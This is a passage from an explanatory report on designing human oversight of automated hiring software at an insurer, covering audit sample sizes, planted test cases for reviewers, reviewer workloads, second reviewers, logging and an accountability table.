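(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰

If the error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 refusals has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher error rate, so finding one puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 1%. At six minutes each, the review takes 30 hours. Reviewing 50 refusals would take only five hours, but the upper limit after a clean sample would be about 6%.

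With a limit of 1%, up to 100 in every 10,000 refusals could still be wrong. The limit also holds only if the recruiter recognises every mistake in the sample. If she recognises only half, the true error rate could be about 2%. The error rate in a small group could also be higher than the limit for all refusals. If 30 of the 300 applicants had foreign degrees, finding no mistakes among them would give an upper limit of nearly 10% for that group.

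The insurer's call-centre vacancy produces only 280 refusals, so the insurer would have to combine several vacancies to get a sample this large. It should combine only vacancies that used the same software and settings, and start a new sample when either changes.

Software can also pick out refusals that look suspicious. A counterfactual audit checks whether a decision would have changed if a detail about the applicant had been different. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) warns that a threshold that flags too much gives reviewers too many cases, while one that flags too little misses harm. A threshold tuned on one set of data also worked poorly on another. Reviewers may find more mistakes per hour with these flags than with a random sample, but they still need the sample, because otherwise they would see only the kinds of mistake the software can detect.

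### Testing the reviewers

The sampling calculation depends on how many mistakes a reviewer recognises, which the insurer can measure by planting test cases that contain mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, says human oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Without test cases, an employer can't easily tell whether its reviewers have that effect.

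Suppose the insurer adds 20 invented applicants whom the software has wrongly refused, and the recruiter catches 16 of them. If she also catches 80% of real mistakes, the upper limit from the clean sample rises from 1% to 1.25%. With only 20 test cases, her true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 60%, which would raise the limit to about 1.7%. The insurer should also add some correct refusals, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch all 20 mistakes.

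The best evidence for this measure comes from training in simulated process control. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw the system make errors during training relied on it less afterwards. That is useful if they had relied on it too much, but it doesn't necessarily mean their judgment improved. None of these studies tested planted cases in live hiring.

A planted case also needs an answer that nobody disputes. For example, the software might have refused an applicant for lacking a licence that is in her file. Whether someone would fit in well with the team has no such answer, so a reviewer may do well on the tests and badly on the hardest real cases. She may also learn to recognise invented CVs, so the insurer should base the planted CVs on real ones, with permission and without names, and remove them before they take anyone's interview slot.

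### Time, second reviewers and records

A reviewer who has 30 seconds for each file can't use most of these measures. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely in medicine, and that doctors' employers can reduce it but not reliably remove it. The earlier studies of recruiters didn't test how many minutes a reviewer needs for each CV.

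If the insurer allows six minutes per file and at most four hours of review a day, one recruiter can review 40 files a day and finish the sample of 300 in seven and a half days. She should spend the rest of her day on different work, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that stimulating tasks and autonomy are important for overseers. If the insurer doesn't hire enough reviewers, files will pile up until someone raises the limit or lets the software decide them.

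Sensitive access may justify a second reviewer. If each reviewer independently misses one dishonest administrator in ten, both will miss only one in 100. But if the second always accepts the first's decision, they will still miss one in ten. In a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The insurer should therefore give its two reviewers different evidence. One could compare the administrator's face with his photo ID while the other calls his former employers. Neither should see the other's conclusion before recording their own.

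Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each independently doubts 10% of honest applicants, 19% of honest applicants will be doubted by at least one reviewer. As with any other flag, a doubt should lead to another check rather than a rejection.

Logs let the insurer check later what a reviewer did. If she has to write a reason only when she overrides the software, agreeing is less work, so the insurer should ask for one sentence either way, naming the fact in the application that decided the outcome. It can also record which pages she opened and for how long, as Kupfer's dashboard did. These records lose much of their value once they become targets. A recruiter who knows that her manager counts page views will open more pages, and one who has 40 reasons to write will start pasting the same sentence. Someone has to check a few of the reasons against the applications.

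### Who decides, who may stop it and who answers

Gaube and colleagues separate the people who correct individual outputs from those who watch for patterns and those who enforce the rules. At the insurer, recruiters could correct individual decisions, the head of recruitment could look for patterns and change the software's settings, and a compliance officer could enforce the law. The process for hiring a systems administrator might then look like this:

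| Stage | Who decides | Who may stop it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, knock-out rules and pass mark | Hiring manager | Head of recruitment | Hiring manager |
| Routine questions and scheduling | Software | Any recruiter | Head of recruitment |
| Refusals by rule or score | Software | Any recruiter, for one applicant; compliance officer, for all | Head of recruitment |
| Appeals and sampled refusals | Recruiter from another team | Compliance officer | That recruiter |
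| Final interview and conditional offer | Hiring manager | Head of recruitment | Hiring manager |
| Identity and background checks | Security officer | Security manager | Security officer |
| Passwords | Security manager, after the IT manager's separate check | Either manager | Security manager |

Software decides at two of these stages, but a person is accountable for the result at every stage. The last column lists only one person per stage so that nobody can assume a colleague is dealing with a problem. That person can also change or halt the stage, which keeps them out of the moral crumple zone. In the EU, the insurer would probably also need a recruiter to decide the score-based refusals, unless it has a legal ground for automating them.

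Suppose the software refuses a good applicant because it doesn't recognise her foreign degree. She appeals, and a recruiter from another team reads her application without seeing the score. He recognises the degree and puts her back in the process while the vacancy is still open. He doesn't report to the hiring manager, who might want to close the vacancy quickly. Colorado's August draft would have required employers to shield reviewers from managerial pressure, according to Byte Back. The recruiter then reports the error to the head of recruitment, who searches for other applicants with the same degree, corrects the rule and runs their applications again. If she doesn't act, the compliance officer can pause all automated refusals until she does.

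The head of recruitment can answer for the software's rejections only if she has the staff to check them. If the HR director won't pay for the 30 hours that the sample takes, she can no longer tell how often the software is wrong. The insurer should then put the director's name in the last column instead of hers.
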